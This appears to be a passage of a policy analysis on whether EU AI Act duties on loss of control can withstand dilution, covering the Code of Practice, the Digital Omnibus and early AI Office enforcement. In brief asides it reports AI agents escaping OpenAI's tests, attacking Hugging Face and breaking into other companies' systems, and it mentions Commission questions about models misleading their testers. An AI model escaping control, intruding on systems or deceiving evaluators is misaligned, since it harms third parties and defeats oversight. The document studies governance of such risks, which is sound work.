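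A stronger argument is that officials need to know about the danger. Suppose a company asks why it must test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, when making one is already a crime. The question is serious because, as the Elcano Royal Institute explains, the Act's drafters deliberately left much malicious use to other laws to avoid duplication. An official who thinks of the rule as consumer protection may agree that the test is redundant, while one who knows the real reason for it can answer that AI makes such crimes easier to commit, so the prospect of prosecution is a weak deterrent.

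A replacement reason can also become an argument against the rule. If advocates promoted the testing duty as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, and the tests then delay a company's release of its new model in Europe by six months, an official who accepted their argument has grounds to relax the duty. She understands the reason she heard, but it no longer supports the rule. This seems a bigger danger than ignorance, though how big depends on the reason. An official who wanted the tests for security would be much less troubled by a late release.

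The last step of the argument is the weakest, because officials can learn about the danger from someone else. Recital 110 mentions it, the Code of Practice defines it, and by September 2026 company leaders were describing it on television and in newspapers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI governance researcher who spoke at the India summit, as chair of the Act's scientific panel. One group's silence leaves officials uninformed only if these other sources fail too. But an explanation given to an official in a meeting is lost when that official changes jobs, and the AI Office's technology specialists can stay for at most six years. What a group puts in writing therefore matters more to how long a rule lasts than what it says in conversation.

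Knowing the reason for a rule doesn't protect it by itself. President Biden's executive order on AI was openly about safety, and President Trump revoked it. Trump's officials understood the order's purpose but disagreed with it, and revoking it took one signature. The AI Act is much harder to repeal, whatever reasons its supporters gave for it.

### Five routes to dilution

Opponents of a rule can try to weaken it once it is adopted, without repealing it, and the Act leaves at least five ways to do this.

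| Route | Who decides | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the Act | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Either institution can refuse |
| Raising the computing threshold | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council can object, normally within three months |
| Rewriting the guidelines | The Commission | A court, if somebody brings a case |
| Revising the Code of Practice | The drafters, with the Commission judging the result | The Commission can find the new Code inadequate |
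| Enforcing the duties lightly | The AI Office | Mostly publicity and questions from MEPs |

When legislators amend the Act, they argue about its merits again, so the reasons in circulation matter. A defender needs one that covers the particular clause under attack. Consumer trust helps defend outside evaluation, but it is little help if someone proposes deleting the assessment of loss of control.

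The computing threshold needs closer watching. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a Commission decision to change it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The EU treaties require a majority of all MEPs for the Parliament to object, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Neither institution can amend the decision.

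Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which leaves room for judgement. Raising it might sensibly keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted, or it might exempt some models that are still dangerous. An MEP has a few months to work out which it would do. If she has heard only that the rules restrain large American companies, she may be satisfied with any threshold that still covers OpenAI.

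Guidelines involve the courts, which give much less weight to the reasons advocates give in public. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, as the unofficial guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. But in *Nilsson*, a 1998 case about cattle breeding, the EU's Court of Justice held that recitals can't justify a reading clearly contrary to the wording of the articles. Within that limit, the Court considers a provision's context and the law's purpose. It finds the purpose mainly in the text, so an advocate's newspaper article about trust or speech about extinction would hardly affect a judgment.

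Both sides could find support in the Act's text. The AI Office could cite Recital 110 to show that systemic risk includes loss of control. A company could argue that a narrow reading helps the uptake of trustworthy AI, which is one of the Act's general aims. Those aims, which the Omnibus repeats in its opening recital, also include the smooth working of the single market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An advocate who argued for plain words in Recital 110 before 2024 therefore did more to protect the rule in court than she could with any argument now.

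This partly supports the reply that advocates can talk about trust in public as long as the text names the danger. But the plainest wording, the phrase "loss of control" and its definition, is in the Code, and the Omnibus says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

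The European Parliament and Council describe this change as simplification, and companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. But it removes one way the Code's wording could have gained more legal force. If a future version left out loss of control, the Commission would have to decide whether the rest still covered Article 55, which refers only to systemic risks in general. Its decision would depend heavily on what the officials in charge thought the article was for.

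Whether the rules are enforced lightly depends even more on officials' views. The Commission chooses whether to act on an alert from the scientific panel, which companies to question and what to ask them, and outsiders can rarely challenge those choices in court. A staff shortage can have the same effect as a lack of conviction. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people just before its powers took effect.

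The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so budget negotiators can still decide what is adequate. It also expanded the Office's duties to include supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the Office's staff doesn't grow to match, officials will have less time for each duty and will have to decide which ones can wait.

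### What the drafters of the Code removed

The Code went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July. This process diluted the Code, in a sense, before it was adopted, and it provides early evidence of which subjects could withstand pressure.

The November draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final Code specifies four. It treats automated AI research as something that can give rise to other risks, rather than as a separate risk. By March, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider, and the final Code doesn't require them to assess it in every case.

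Discrimination lost its place in the Code, while loss of control kept its own. On a simple version of the brittleness argument, loss of control should have been more at risk, because it was the least familiar subject on the list and many of its supporters preferred not to talk about it. Discrimination is a long-standing concern of EU law, and the groups that defended its place in the Code said openly why they cared.

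The Act's focus on dangers specific to the most advanced models probably explains part of this, since much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. The drafters explain another part. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who has worried publicly about losing control of AI for years, so he already knew why the entry was there. His presence fits the brittleness argument well, since it put an informed defender in charge of some of the drafting, but it also shows that defenders can learn the reason without hearing it from lobbyists.

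The safety chapter lists risks and sets out companies' duties for each one. A softer verb or a new exception could make those duties easier to meet without removing any risk from the list. So opponents of listing loss of control may have won concessions even though it stayed.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus was the first real attempt to reopen the Act. Its largest effect was on high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses and in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, education and border control among the uses, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the products.

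| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies have to take measures to support it |
| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them from 2 December 2026 |
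| Duties on models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No change |

The delay weakens the high-risk duties as well as postponing them, because a system already on sale when they begin is generally exempt until the company significantly changes its design. Systems that companies start selling in the extra 12 or 16 months may therefore never have to comply, except that those intended for public authorities must do so by August 2030 in any case. But legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to when technical standards are ready, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

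The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the test for systemic risk and the duties that follow from it, or the articles on the Commission's powers over model providers and the fines those providers face. So legislators kept the rules with the most alarming purpose intact, but postponed rules that supporters had openly defended for years as protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

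Legislators didn't weaken the systemic-risk duties when they had the chance, even though they were pursuing the competitiveness agenda and many advocates had said little about catastrophe for two years. This doesn't prove that reframing is harmless, because the two sets of rules differ in too many other ways.

The systemic-risk duties affect fewer companies than the high-risk duties. The Commission sent its questions about safety to about ten firms, according to TVN24, and most of the leading developers are American. The high-risk duties apply to banks, employers, insurers and manufacturers in every member state, which can each complain to their own government and MEPs. The sovereignty argument may even have protected the systemic-risk duties, since few European companies, with the obvious exception of Mistral, stood to gain from relaxing them.

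The two sets of rules were also at different stages. The technical standards meant to help companies meet the high-risk duties were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The European Parliament and Council give both delays as the reason for the new dates and say they don't mean to reduce the level of protection. Model providers had no such excuse, because the Code had been ready since July 2025 and the largest companies had signed it. Postponing a duty that hasn't started is also easier than suspending one that companies already have to meet.

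Alarm about the most advanced models is a third possible explanation, but the timing limits how much it can explain. The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so legislators may have had it in mind, but they can't have been reacting to the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests.

The fate of the high-risk duties is also evidence against the brittleness argument. Everyone involved knew why the Act regulates software that decides who gets a job or a loan. Opponents of the duties didn't have to dispute that purpose, because they could say the rules weren't ready. A practical objection can weaken a rule even when everyone understands and shares its purpose, and in those cases the reason its supporters first gave probably doesn't matter.

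The ban on AI for making sexual images without consent is the opposite case. It entered the Act through a law intended to simplify it, at a time when the EU wanted fewer rules. The Elcano Royal Institute had identified such images as a gap, and legislators justified closing it by directly naming the harm, abuse of women and children. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Plainly stated harm can therefore win new rules even in an unfavourable climate. But these apps already had many victims, and advocates who warn of losing control of AI can't point to victims of the outcome they fear most.

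The available evidence does not show what arguments AI safety advocates made to legislators in the spring of 2026, while the Omnibus was under negotiation. CeSIA's newsletter attacked the simplification plans, and Uuk reports that in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, but neither source describes those arguments. Without such an account, nobody can say whether the systemic-risk duties survived because advocates talked about catastrophe, because they avoided it, or for reasons unrelated to the advocates.

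### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Since then, the AI Office's conduct has been the best evidence of whether the rules are being weakened, because the Office could have left these powers unused.

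The AI Office began using these powers the same month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies according to Mondaq, or about 20 according to Virkkunen. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model itself.

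Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. He says the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which was still empty in April. The whistleblower channel could make the rules less brittle, because an engineer who knows why a test exists can now tell the Office that her company has stopped running it properly, even if nobody there had thought to ask.

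Virkkunen's broad reading of the safety duties has so far made one of them stricter. In Lisbon in November, she told journalists that companies with very capable models must have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't explicitly say that outsiders must do it. She told TVN24 that the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

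The Commission also toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents.

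Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed an October report by Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all. The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. But in Lisbon three days later, Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could still do. The October "investigation" was therefore probably an informal inquiry, and the public reports describe questions and warnings, not fines.

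The Commission's new questions are ones that somebody worried about control would ask. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed reports but sometimes didn't seem to know what their own agents were doing.

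In mid-November, according to Uuk, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The drafters of the Code had taken automated research off the list of separate risks, but the Office was still following it a year and a half later, even though very few customers would ask it to. This suggests that officials have some understanding of the rules they inherited.

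This is a weak test, though, because AI agents had just broken into other companies' systems, and an official who cared only about cybersecurity would have sent much the same questions. The claim that these rules are brittle is about what happens when they are inconvenient and nothing in the news supports them. The Office has not yet had to enforce these duties in a year without such news.

### What would count as evidence

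Comparing the rules for high-risk systems with those for advanced models can't settle the question, because the two sets of rules differ in almost everything. It would be better to compare duties within the systemic-risk rules, which involve the same companies and officials. Security is a strong reason to protect model weights, but no accepted reason strongly supports assessing loss of control. If replacement reasons make rules easier to weaken, the duty to assess loss of control should weaken first.

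Several observations would support the brittleness claim:

- The drafters of a revised Code make loss of control optional but keep cyber offence. They justify this by the cost to companies, and no official asks what the entry was for.
- The AI Office keeps asking companies about attacks and thefts but stops asking whether their models mislead the people who test them.
- The Commission raises the computing threshold so far that some of the most capable models escape, and no MEP or minister objects or asks why.

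Others would undermine it:

- Loss of control stays in the Code through a revision at a time when no recent incident has frightened anyone.
- Officials who join the AI Office after 2026 defend the entry in their own words, although the groups that briefed them had talked only about trust or sovereignty.
- Laws that name catastrophe openly weaken just as fast. California's requirement to assess catastrophic risk from internal models would be a useful comparison.

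Researchers could start collecting some of this evidence now. EU residents can request Commission documents, including position papers and notes of meetings with lobbyists, though the Commission often withholds parts of them. Advocates have the rest of the evidence. If they kept a dated record of the reasons they gave each official and published it after a few years, others could check whether the officials who had heard about loss of control defended the rule better than those who had heard about trust.
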